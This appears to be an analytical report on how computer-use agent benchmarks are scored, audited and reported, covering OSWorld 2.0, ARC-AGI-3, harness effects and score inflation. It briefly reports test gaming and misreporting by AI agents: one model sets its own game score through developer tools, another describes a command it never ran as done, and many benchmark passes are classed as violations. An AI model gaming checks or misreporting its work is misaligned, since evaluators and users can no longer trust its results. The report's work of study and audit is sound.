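Reviewers chose the earliest error that made the attempt fail as the cause, even if a later error was more noticeable. In one WorkArena attempt, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The first click did no harm, since the agent could still have tried something else. The attempt failed because the agent didn't detect that the clicks were useless, so the cause was a failure in checking and feedback. If it had detected this but couldn't find another approach, the cause would have been a failure in planning. Reviewers have to read the agent's reasoning as well as its clicks to tell these causes apart.

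This rule stops one mistake from counting several times, but it hides later errors. Suppose the agent in the expense claim clicks the wrong entry in a list of account codes and submits the form without checking it. The wrong click counts as the cause, and the missing check doesn't appear in the results, even though checking could have caught the mistake. This may be why missed or faulty checks were recorded as the cause of only 4 of the 122 failures, and stopping too early of only 8. OSWorld 2.0, which recorded every problem found in a run, reported premature stops or false claims of completion far more often.

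The order of the top two causes is uncertain because they are only five failures apart and the two models agreed only moderately on causes (kappa 0.41). The low share for execution is more reliable. Even if all 14 attempts in the last two rows were execution errors, execution would total 31, well below the 43 for planning. However, none of the listed causes covers misreading text or an object in an image, so we can't tell from these shares whether misreading matters less here than it did in MM-ToolSandBox.

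### A script that succeeds without looking

A benchmark can also give a high score to an agent that can't do the task in general. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, built an agent that contains no model. They ran a leading model on a benchmark and kept one successful recording for each task it completed. A script of about one megabyte then repeated the recorded clicks, taps and keystrokes without receiving any screenshots.

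| Benchmark | Source model | Model's score | Script's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script roughly tied with its source model on OSWorld and beat it by almost nine points on MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The MobileWorld result covers only 96 of the 201 tasks, because the others needed outside services or didn't run reliably on the researchers' machines. The team designed its own benchmark, DigiWorld, so that replaying a recording would rarely work.

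The script can beat its source because it keeps only the successes. Suppose the source model succeeds on a task with probability p and makes k independent attempts. If at least one succeeds, the script has a recording. If the test always starts in the same state and responds to the same actions in the same way, the recording will work again. The script therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

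This is the model's pass@k on that task. For p = 0.5 and k = 5, it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%, so a model that fails half the time can produce a script that almost always passes. The script's expected score, averaged over all the tasks, equals the source model's pass@k. In practice, the script can do slightly worse because real programs don't behave exactly the same way every time.

How much a script built from a model's successes outscores the model depends on how those successes are spread across tasks. If the model succeeds half the time on every task, a script built from five attempts would complete 96.9% of tasks on average. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, the script would complete only 50%. Newer models on OSWorld seem closer to the second case. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents' speed, GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 OSWorld tasks five times. It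 fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. It averaged 87.2%, and a script built from its successes would complete 88% at most.

The replay experiment shows that success on a fixed test is weak evidence that an agent could cope if a button moved or a name changed. It doesn't show that the models had memorized the tasks, because Opus had to solve each OSWorld task by looking at the screen before the script could copy the solution. But if successful recordings ended up in a model's training data, its score could rise without any improvement in its general ability.

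D'Oro and colleagues also argue against using pass@k for agents that change things. A programmer can run five candidate programs and keep the one that works, but an agent that pays the wrong person on its first attempt has still sent that money, even if it pays the right person on its second.

DigiWorld prevents most replays by varying the test. It has 387 types of task across 15 purpose-built Android apps, including email, banking and shopping apps. In a task to send someone money, the benchmark can change the amount, the recipient, the app's contacts, past transactions, colours and layout, and the screen where the agent starts. These variations produce more than 3.2 million versions of its tasks.

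Random variation could create broken tasks, so a program checks the combinations before any agent runs. It confirms that the people and records named in a task exist, that the account holds enough money for a payment, and that the task isn't already complete at the start. After each attempt, a checker looks for the result in the app's database. The script still succeeded on a few simple tasks, such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place.

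Opus's success rate on the same task also moved up or down by an average of 16 percentage points when only the app's visual theme changed. Some of that is probably chance, since two sets of 20 attempts by an agent with a constant 50% success rate would differ by about 13 points on average. DigiWorld covers only phone apps, so it doesn't show how much OSWorld scores depend on fixed starting states.

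### Variation between attempts and between training runs

A finished model's average score over many tasks can be quite stable. GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% with partial credit in *cua-speedrun*, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points over five runs. Results on a single long task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though the software started each run in an identical state. On an expense reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three possible sources of this variation: randomness in the model and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and changes in the agent's plan.

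Detecting a small improvement can take many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which covers coding agents, cites an estimate that detecting a two-point gain on a 500-task benchmark takes about 9 runs and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't capture all the uncertainty, though, because an agent might do better or worse on other tasks of the same kind. D'Oro and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on their DigiWorld results. A 95% interval should contain the true score 95% of the time. Intervals that accounted only for variation between attempts contained it 17% of the time. Adding variation between versions of each task raised this to 56%, and adding the choice of tasks as well raised it to 95%.

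Training a model adds another source of variation. Sahu and Pandey (2026) measured this in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, using Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter model, on copies of websites such as Indeed and Fiverr. Holo3 had a typical failure on each site. On Fiverr, for example, it sometimes placed a correct order, then kept going and placed a second one. They trained it to take the right action at the point of failure, repeated the training five times, and tested each trained model on new recordings of the same situation.

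Holo3 reliably learned to stop after the order, choosing the right action 97% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points. It learned to click Indeed's filter for remote jobs much less consistently. The five trained models clicked it in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of test cases.

To find out where the variation came from, the researchers collected three separate batches of training data and trained eight models on each. On the Indeed task, the choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance, and the random seed, which controls the random choices during training, accounted for about 10%. Most of the rest was unexplained variation between training runs. On the two easier tasks, the batch mattered less and unexplained variation was the largest part. Retesting a trained model on the same screens gave the same result, so repeated tests would not have revealed the variation between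 training runs.

The researchers withdrew two earlier conclusions. They had concluded that Holo3 improved steadily with more training examples, but this didn't hold up with new batches of data. They had also concluded that training couldn't teach it the Indeed click at all, because the trained model failed all 14 test cases, but that model turned out to come from an unlucky training run. Ten training runs on this task seemed to fall into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. If so, the average describes neither group, but the statistical evidence for the split is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

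They also estimated how often chance could turn a real improvement into an apparent loss. If training runs have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 42 points. A real improvement of 7.7 points, the size of one published gain on AndroidWorld, would then look like a loss 33% to 44% of the time. The 30 points come from one model choosing single actions in situations where it used to fail. Scores on whole benchmarks may vary much less, so the estimate doesn't show that a third of published gains are wrong.

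How the researchers ran the model could also change the result. In one test of whole tasks, a trained model succeeded in five out of five attempts, then in zero out of five with identical settings. The server was reloading the model before each attempt, and keeping it loaded made the results stable. After this fix, the model trained for a LinkedIn task completed it in 8 of 20 attempts, compared with 0 of 15 for the untrained model.

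### Wrong successes

Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so their audit doesn't show how often a benchmark passes faulty work. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) looked for such cases by making small changes to correct solutions and running the official checkers on the results. The checkers rejected 252 of the 261 runs altered to have missing work or wrong values, and in the other nine the change hadn't affected the outcome. But they were much worse at detecting runs that completed the task and also did something nobody had asked for.

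One task in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, is to request money from three colleagues who haven't paid their share of a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one colleague received it twice. The run still passed because the checker checks for a request to each person but doesn't count the requests. Adding a count fixed the problem.

The July audit found no runs that WorkArena had wrongly marked as failures, but WorkArena's form checker was too lenient. A script on the web page sets a marker when an agent fills in a field that isn't part of the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the marker before the checker can read it. When the checker ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that contained an unrequested entry. Running it after every field caught many of these entries, but not text typed into the last field before submission.

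These results don't measure how often agents benefit from the gaps. Abrich wrote the changes after reading the checkers' code, so the changes aren't a random sample of mistakes. Agents made a payment request in 249 older AppWorld runs and repeated it in 29 of them, but all 29 runs failed anyway.

Newer benchmarks have lenient checkers too. *Veritas* (2026) examined Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 collection of professional tasks, and confirmed that the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks either accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. Of 158 problems that survived review, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict. In one task, the agent has to match transactions to customers, but the checker compares only five totals and gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". A faulty checker doesn't necessarily mean that any agent received credit it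 hadn't earned, and leading agents score below 1% on the benchmark's hardest tasks.

The rate of undeserved successes can also differ greatly between models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reviewed passes on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and classed 71 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 104 as violations, but none of GPT-6 Astra's 96. If this is also true of visual and web tasks, applying the same correction for undeserved successes to every model would lower some scores too much and others too little.

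AI judges can catch mistakes that a fixed program misses, but they also accept some false successes. *OSReward* (2026), a collection of human-labelled agent attempts, includes one in which the agent never ran a required command but described its work as if it had. Several judges passed it. Sun, Yu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's verdicts matched the human labels on 89.5% of the whole collection but only 67.3% of its hardest part.

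None of these audits measured how many recorded successes are wrong on OSWorld 2.0, OSWorld-Pro, Odysseys or KNOWS. OSWorld 2.0 did compare its AI judge with people, but the judge decides only a small part of the score. To estimate the rate, reviewers would need a random sample of recorded successes, along with the files and records each agent left behind, since a duplicate payment may not show up in the last screenshot. The sample would also have to be fairly large, because even if reviewers found no errors in 100 successes, the true rate could still be almost 4%.

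## Experiments that change the software around the model

To find failures caused by the harness, the software around the model, researchers keep the model, change the harness and run the same tasks again. An audit can catch a checker that rejects good work, but it can't catch these failures, because the harness kept the model from doing good work and the checker correctly recorded a failure.

If the model succeeds after the software around it is changed, its earlier failure didn't show that it lacked the ability. The system still failed, and anyone relying on it would have been left with an unpaid claim or an empty document. If the model fails again, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may lack the ability or the change may have missed the real obstacle. Two earlier comparisons were of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in MM-ToolSandBox when it wrote code, and Claude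 Opus 4.7 did better in OSWorld 2.0 when it could batch its tool calls.

### A simpler prompt for clicking

Even the wording of a prompt can matter a great deal. Showdown Clicks, a 2025 benchmark from the startup General Agents, has around 500 screenshots, each with an instruction and a box around the right place to click. In the company's results, the largest Qwen-2.5-VL model, with 72 billion parameters, scored about 20% with a prompt that offered a long list of possible actions, such as scrolling, waiting, dragging and typing.

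A developer then tried the version with 3 billion parameters. In his prompt, he allowed only clicking, stated the image size and asked for the position in a short tag, the format that seemed to suit this model. The model scored 50%.

These two figures come from different models, so they don't measure the prompt's effect on either one. On OSWorld-G, another clicking test, the developer got 43% with the same small model that had a published score of 27%. The simpler prompt also removes part of the job, because an agent on a real desktop has to decide whether to click at all. The 50% is the better estimate of how well the model finds things on a screen, though the 20% may be a better guide to how a similar model would do inside an agent with many possible actions.

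### Five factors in every combination

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, released in October 2026, tests much larger changes. Its agents write code in a sandbox that contains several specialist AI models, each with a short description. To complete a task, the agent normally has to choose the right specialist, prepare the data and write a program to run it. There are four tasks:

- Estimate the redshift of 20 galaxies from images. Redshift measures how far the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light. The hard part is preparing the images the way the specialist expects.
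- Decide which of 613 human DNA sequences are promoters, the regions where cells begin reading a gene. The agent has to train the specialist further before using it.
- Predict how 300 RNA molecules fold, which requires turning the specialist's raw output into valid structures.
- Answer 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy. Here the specialist is worse than the agent's own model, so the agent should ignore it.

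Only the galaxy task uses images, and none of the tasks involves clicking through a website. So the study is evidence about how harnesses affect agents in general, not about how well agents read screens.

The researchers varied five factors. Combining all their settings gives 432 configurations, and each configuration ran five times on each task, for 8,640 runs. For the three tasks where the specialist is better than the agent's own model, they calculated the share of the gap that the agent closed:

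G = (S − B) / (R − B)

S is the agent's score, B is the score its model gets by answering directly, and R is the score the specialist gets when someone uses it correctly. The size of a factor's effect is the difference in average G between its best and worst settings, divided by the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same configuration. An effect of 1 means the best and worst settings differ by about as much as identical runs typically vary.

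| Factor | Settings | Galaxies | DNA | RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Nothing extra; the specialist's name; also how to load and call it; also a full recipe | 1.45 | 1.93 | 1.50 |
| Model | Qwen3.5 with 35, 122 or 397 billion parameters | 0.17 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | None; discarded after each step; kept | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Time budget | 5, 10 or 20 minutes | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
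| Verification | Four prompts, from no request to a ban on submitting without convincing evidence | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information came first on all three tasks. Agents located and ran the right specialist in at least 94% of runs, but they had trouble with the details of operating it.

The galaxy task is scored by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is what an agent would get by guessing the average redshift for every galaxy. Agents given 20 minutes averaged −0.71 with no extra information, −0.52 with the specialist's name and −0.38 with instructions for loading it. With the full recipe, every completed run scored 0.753, the same as the specialist.

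Most of the gain on this task thus came from the recipe, a finished plan. These agents could carry out a plan but could not devise one, whereas the small web agents that Aghzal and colleagues tested often failed even with a good plan. The recipe also partly explains the ranking, because the researchers varied information from nothing to a complete solution but varied time only from 5 to 20 minutes and used models from a single family. A wider range of models or time limits might have changed the order.

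The order changed with Claude Sonnet 5, for which time mattered more than information. Sonnet 5 made less than half as many tool calls as the largest Qwen model and about a fifth as many tool errors, yet it closed less of the gap on average.

More time could make results worse. Without extra information, agents' average R² on the galaxy task fell from −0.43 with 5 minutes to −0.71 with 20. With loading instructions, the same increase in time raised it from −0.61 to −0.38. The researchers suggest that when an agent doesn't know what to do, it spends the added time pursuing a wrong approach. On Odysseys, too, extra steps helped a strong model far more than a small one.

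Asking agents to check their work had almost no effect. Even with the strictest prompt, only 22% of runs compared the answer with reference data, up from 19% with no request, and about three quarters checked only the answer's format. The researchers then gave two models a tool that scored the current answer against the correct solution. The share of runs with a real check roughly tripled, and scores rose on every task. Agents used the tool to find the answer by trial and error in only 4.4% of runs. Ordinary offices have no such tool, so the gain is an upper estimate of what better checking could achieve. A realistic harness might compare an expense claim with the receipt, which would catch fewer mistakes.

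The model got 96.7% of the astronomy questions right when it answered directly, but averaged 68.5% as an agent. It used the weaker specialist in 99.8% of agent runs, and its average was close to the specialist's own 67.1%. The setup hid knowledge the model had, but the model also contributed to the drop by never questioning the specialist. The scoring tool helped little.

Chance had a large effect on scores throughout. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

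### ARC-AGI-3 with and without the model's earlier reasoning

A larger example of the harness's influence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People see coloured shapes on a grid, while models receive the same grid as text, with 64 rows and 64 columns of numbers that stand for colours. Misreading a blurred image therefore can't explain the models' failures.

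The score compares the number of actions an agent uses on each level with the number used by a typical person who completed it. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean the agent finished 70% of the games.

Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and OpenAI examined its attempts to find out why the score was still low. The model thought for a long time before each action and made little progress, which looked like poor reasoning.

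OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. In the expense claim, an agent with this harness would have to work out the right account code again before every click.

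OpenAI changed two settings in the harness, the software around the model. The new harness kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Someone who saw only the replays could have blamed the model for all of its confusion, when the harness had caused some of it.

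ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The second harness, the provider adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed. For GPT-6 Astra, these features preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. Neither harness tells the model the rules of a game.

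The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores on games that ARC Prize has not published, and the cost of each run in thousands of dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
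| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness, and the run cost less. ARC Prize runs each test only once, but a gap this wide at all six settings is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in notes, which the harness keeps. Each setting was run only once, so the difference could also be partly luck.

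The gap narrowed with the next version but didn't close. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its adapter in November 2026 and 70.3% in the standard harness, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Other companies' models show gaps too:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
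| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2, presumably with an adapter, since that is far above the model's standard score. The harness used changes which model ranks first.

### The case for a common harness and for a tailored one

ARC Prize wants to compare models under equal conditions. If every company can adjust the harness, outsiders can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or more work on the software. A common harness removes the difference in software. In this case it also separates the leading models better, since their adapter scores are all close to the maximum and within three points of each other.

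The standard harness also tests whether a model can keep good notes. It gives the model all the information needed to solve each game and lets it write down whatever it will need later. ARC Prize believes a future AI with general intelligence should be able to manage under these conditions. By this argument, Astra's low standard score is partly due to its failure to keep good notes.

OpenAI replies that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning visible, as it is in products such as ChatGPT and Codex. Removing that reasoning tests the models in a condition few users will encounter. The same interface can also handicap some models more than others. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked some features. The three gaps in the table differ by up to 31 points, so the standard ranking probably reflects both how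 well each model works with this harness and how well it solves puzzles.

A tailored harness is therefore better for finding out what a model can do, and a common harness is better for comparing models under fixed conditions. Someone choosing an agent for office work needs to know how the complete product performs with the tools and budget they will use, which neither ARC-AGI-3 score measures.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, a gain of about 55 points. Comparing the 7.8% with the 99.9% in the opening summary of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes the gain look like 92 points. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far the other way, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar memory settings in OpenAI's July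 test. That test used the public games, which are somewhat harder, but ARC Prize normally expects scores on the two sets of games to be within 15 points of each other.

### When the harness does part of the work

The adapter keeps thoughts that the model produced itself, while other harnesses contribute more. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues presented Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. This harness makes the model write the rules of each game as a program. The model tests the program against what has happened so far, revises it when a prediction fails, and uses it to plan its next moves.

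With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Part of the increase came from second attempts, because Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The increase is still too large to dismiss, and GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently work out the rules of most of these games once Schema made it work systematically.

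Whether this counts as passing depends on what the test is for. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure exploring, building a model of the game, setting goals and planning. Schema leaves the discoveries to the model but supplies the method, so its score doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol would choose that method unprompted. The harness changes in this section can be compared by what they leave for the model to do:

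| Change | What the harness supplies | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retained reasoning and compaction | Storage and a summary of earlier work | Discover the rules and the goal, and plan |
| Schema | A method for discovering rules and planning | Work out the rules and write them as a program |
| Full recipe for a scientific task | The plan | Carry it out |
| Tool that scores the answer | A correct verdict | Decide when to check, and fix the errors |

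Letting a model keep its earlier reasoning is fair in a test of whether it can discover rules, but it removes much of the difficulty from a test of whether it can decide what to remember.

A model can also make poor use of the memory its harness provides. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose measuring that use separately. An evaluator could insert a fact that contradicts one the agent stored earlier and see whether it updates its record, or make a tool return different kinds of error and see whether the agent changes its plan. They have not yet run these tests. In the expense claim example, the evaluator might change the list of account codes halfway through. An agent that then submits the old code has failed to update its memory, even though the memory store works.

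Sometimes the model writes the extra software itself. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and compare those predictions with what happened. The harness supplied only a place to run code, so these programs are evidence of Astra's ability. ARC Prize nevertheless treats the result as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline could not run programs.

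Testing a harness on unfamiliar tasks is a good way to check whether it contains help that works only on the original test. Schema's scores come from public games, which its designers could study while building it. A similar score on ARC Prize's unpublished games would be stronger evidence that Schema works on games its designers have never seen.

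## How scores changed as new models came out

Scores on long desktop tasks rose quickly with new models, which suggests that the earlier failures didn't mark a lasting limit. The best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 when the benchmark came out in June 2026, and by October several results were above 40%. But the benchmark changed over the same months, so only part of the rise reflects better agents.

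### OSWorld 2.0 results from June to November 2026

According to Steel.dev, which tracks published results for agents, the designers changed the tasks and grading in an August release. Version 2.1 was out by early October. Some developers test only the tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 used the August release with further fixes to tasks and grading scripts, including some that Anthropic had suggested.

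The table combines figures from Anthropic and OpenAI with those in Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026), in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark. The July figures and those for Meta and Google come from Steel.dev. A dash means these sources list no strict score for the run.

| Date in 2026 | Agent | Strict completion (%) | Partial score (%) | Benchmark version | Who ran the test |
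|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | June release | The designers |
| By 10 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 62.6 | 2.0, release not stated | OpenAI |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | – | 70.6 | 2.0, release not stated | Anthropic |
| Not stated | Claude Opus 5 | 31.4 | 68.3 | 2.0, release not stated | Snorkel AI |
| 28 August | Sai | 28.25 | 73.0 | 2.0, release not stated | Simular |
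| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | August release, extra fixes | Anthropic |
| 1 September | Claude Opus 5 | 39.6 | 75.4 | August release, extra fixes | Anthropic |
| By 3 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0 | 66.9 | August release | Meta |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6 | August release, offline subset | OpenAI |
| 3 September | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7 | August release, offline subset | OpenAI |
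| Not stated | Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2 | August release, offline subset | Google |
| By 2 October | Claude Opus 5 | 44.3 | 77.7 | 2.1 | Listed by Snorkel AI |
| 2 October | Sai | 41.7 | 77.3 | 2.1 | Simular |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3 | 2.1, offline subset | Anthropic |
| November | GPT-6 Astra | – | 79.5 | 2.1, offline subset | Listed by Anthropic |

Snorkel's leaderboard lists Opus 5 at maximum effort twice without saying why. Simular's October update gives the higher result as one from version 2.1.

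Opus 5's strict scores range from 31.4% to 44.3%. That 12.9-point spread is larger than the 10.8-point gap between Opus 4.8's launch score and Snorkel's lower result for Opus 5. Comparing Opus 4.8's launch score with Opus 5's score on version 2.1 would therefore more than double the apparent improvement.

Repairs to faulty tasks and checkers probably explain part of the spread. A developer that studies its own model's failures will tend to find checkers that are too strict rather than too lenient. But at least one change made grading stricter. In the dinosaur game, Opus 4.7 opened the browser's developer tools and set its score to 150. Simular reports that an older checker passed this, while the current one gives zero to any run that uses those tools.

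Sai's strict score rose by 13.5 points between August and October. Snorkel's two results for Opus 5 differ by almost the same amount, so the new version of the benchmark could account for nearly all of Sai's gain.

Comparisons are more reliable between runs under the same conditions. In Anthropic's September tests, Fable 5 completed 36.1% of tasks, Opus 5 39.6% and Fable 5.1 41.7%, so the last two were about two tasks apart. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also scored zero on any task where their safeguards intervened, which may have lowered their results slightly. On the offline subset of the August release, GPT-6 Astra's partial score was 6.9 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's and 2.4 points higher than the score the benchmark's designers had measured for Opus 5. Comparing Astra's 72.6% with Fable 5.1's 77.9% is less reliable because the tasks and grading differed, which is why OpenAI left the Fable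 5.1 result out of its table.

These groups allow a rough estimate of the real improvement. Anthropic's best partial score rose 34.5 points, from 54.8% in June to 89.3% in November. Adding up only the gains between models in the same comparison gives about 23 points: 14.9 from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, 2.5 from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, and 5.8 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Points on different versions of the test aren't exactly equivalent, but about a third of the apparent rise seems to have come from changes to the test.

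It is unclear whether agents still struggle with the longest tasks. At launch, the four models with published figures completed none of the 17 longest, and Snorkel's page still describes task length as a hard limit. Fable 5.1's strict score corresponds to completing about 45 of the 108 tasks, but all 45 could be among the 70 that take a skilled person less than 137 minutes. A breakdown of the newer scores by task length would settle this.

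### How a partial score became a "success rate"

Simular, which sells Sai, opened its August post by claiming a "73% success rate", which was the partial score. The strict score, 28.25%, appeared further down.

The next day, in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) called the 73% score both a success rate and a completion rate. Cross told businesses that Sai could handle roughly three quarters of the tasks without human help, and discussed the cost of a "27% failure rate". In fact, Sai left about 72% of the tasks unfinished. It earned an average of 62% of the credit on those tasks, so a business would have received a lot of mostly correct work that still needed someone to find the errors.

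Cross also mentioned that an earlier Simular agent had scored 72.6% on the first OSWorld, just above the human score of 72.36%. Both figures are shares of completed tasks. Putting Sai's 73% beside them makes it look as if agents had also reached human level on the harder benchmark.

Other reports used the right name but left out details. The Next Web (2026) wrote that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but didn't mention that this was a partial score on a subset. Both details are easy to miss in OpenAI's announcement, which gives the score in a sentence, the metric in a table and the explanation of the subset in a footnote. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) labels its figures as partial scores, but ranks Fable 5.1, Astra and Opus 5 in one column without noting that they ran on different tasks. The ranking also includes Yutori's own agent, Navigator n2.

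The two metrics can differ even more on other work. On a benchmark of legal tasks with a median of 56 criteria per task, Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria but met every criterion in only 19.1% of the tasks.

Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it separates them better than strict completion does. Epoch AI charts strict completion and keeps the partial score in its downloadable data. None of the results on the offline subset include a strict score.

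### Agents' Last Exam and METR's time horizons

Scores are even harder to interpret as a trend on Agents' Last Exam, the collection of professional tasks in which auditors found many faulty checkers. In July 2026, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* reported a best score of 26.2%. In September, OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's table also lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 53.6%, and that model was already out by 10 July, so the difference doesn't mean that agents became twice as good in two months. Steelman Labs may have used an older list of results, or the two figures may come from different metrics or setups.

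Snorkel now lists results for version 1.1. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with a pass rate of 47.5%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Qwen 4 with 46.7%. Astra's score is almost 12 points below the 59.3% that OpenAI reported for its predecessor. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at this kind of work, since OpenAI promises better computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. More likely, version 1.1 is harder or the scoring differs, but OpenAI's table doesn't give the version or metric for its 59.3%.

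METR tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Most of METR's tasks involve software development.

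The ability to complete long software tasks doesn't carry over to desktop work. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, yet Fable 5.1 completed fewer than half of the tasks. Part of the difference may be that a programming agent can run its code and read an exact error message, while a desktop agent often has to judge from a screenshot whether an action worked. Strict completion is also a demanding standard, so the two results don't show how much of the difference comes from the screen and how much from the scoring.

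### The dispute over whether computer use is solved

OpenAI's marketing suggests that the problem is largely solved, though the company hasn't said so. It called GPT-6 Astra the world's best computer use model. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the company was presenting the model as the start of an era in which employees never need to click a mouse or type. OpenAI also advertises that Astra can work across websites, desktop programs and internal tools "without APIs", meaning without special connections for software.

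The strongest evidence for this view comes from short tasks. By August 2026, the best agent on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had completed 90.2% of the tasks in the corrected version of the original OSWorld.

Steelman Labs argues that agents mostly succeed by avoiding the graphical interface. When asked to buy a train ticket, for example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus sent the order straight to the website's server instead of using its pages. In another task, GPT-5.5 used a Python script to combine two images when it was supposed to use the image editor GIMP. Steelman Labs also cites WebGames, a set of simple tasks that require an ordinary user's reaction time and control of the mouse. People succeed on more than 95% of them, and models on far fewer. The company concludes that larger models and more tokens are a dead end.

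Both sides have a commercial interest in how these scores are presented. OpenAI, Anthropic, Simular and Yutori charge for agents or the models behind them, and they tend to present partial scores first. Steelman Labs, which is developing a separate model to control the mouse and keyboard, cites the strict score of 20.6%. The partial score for the same run was 54.8% when Steelman Labs published its argument.

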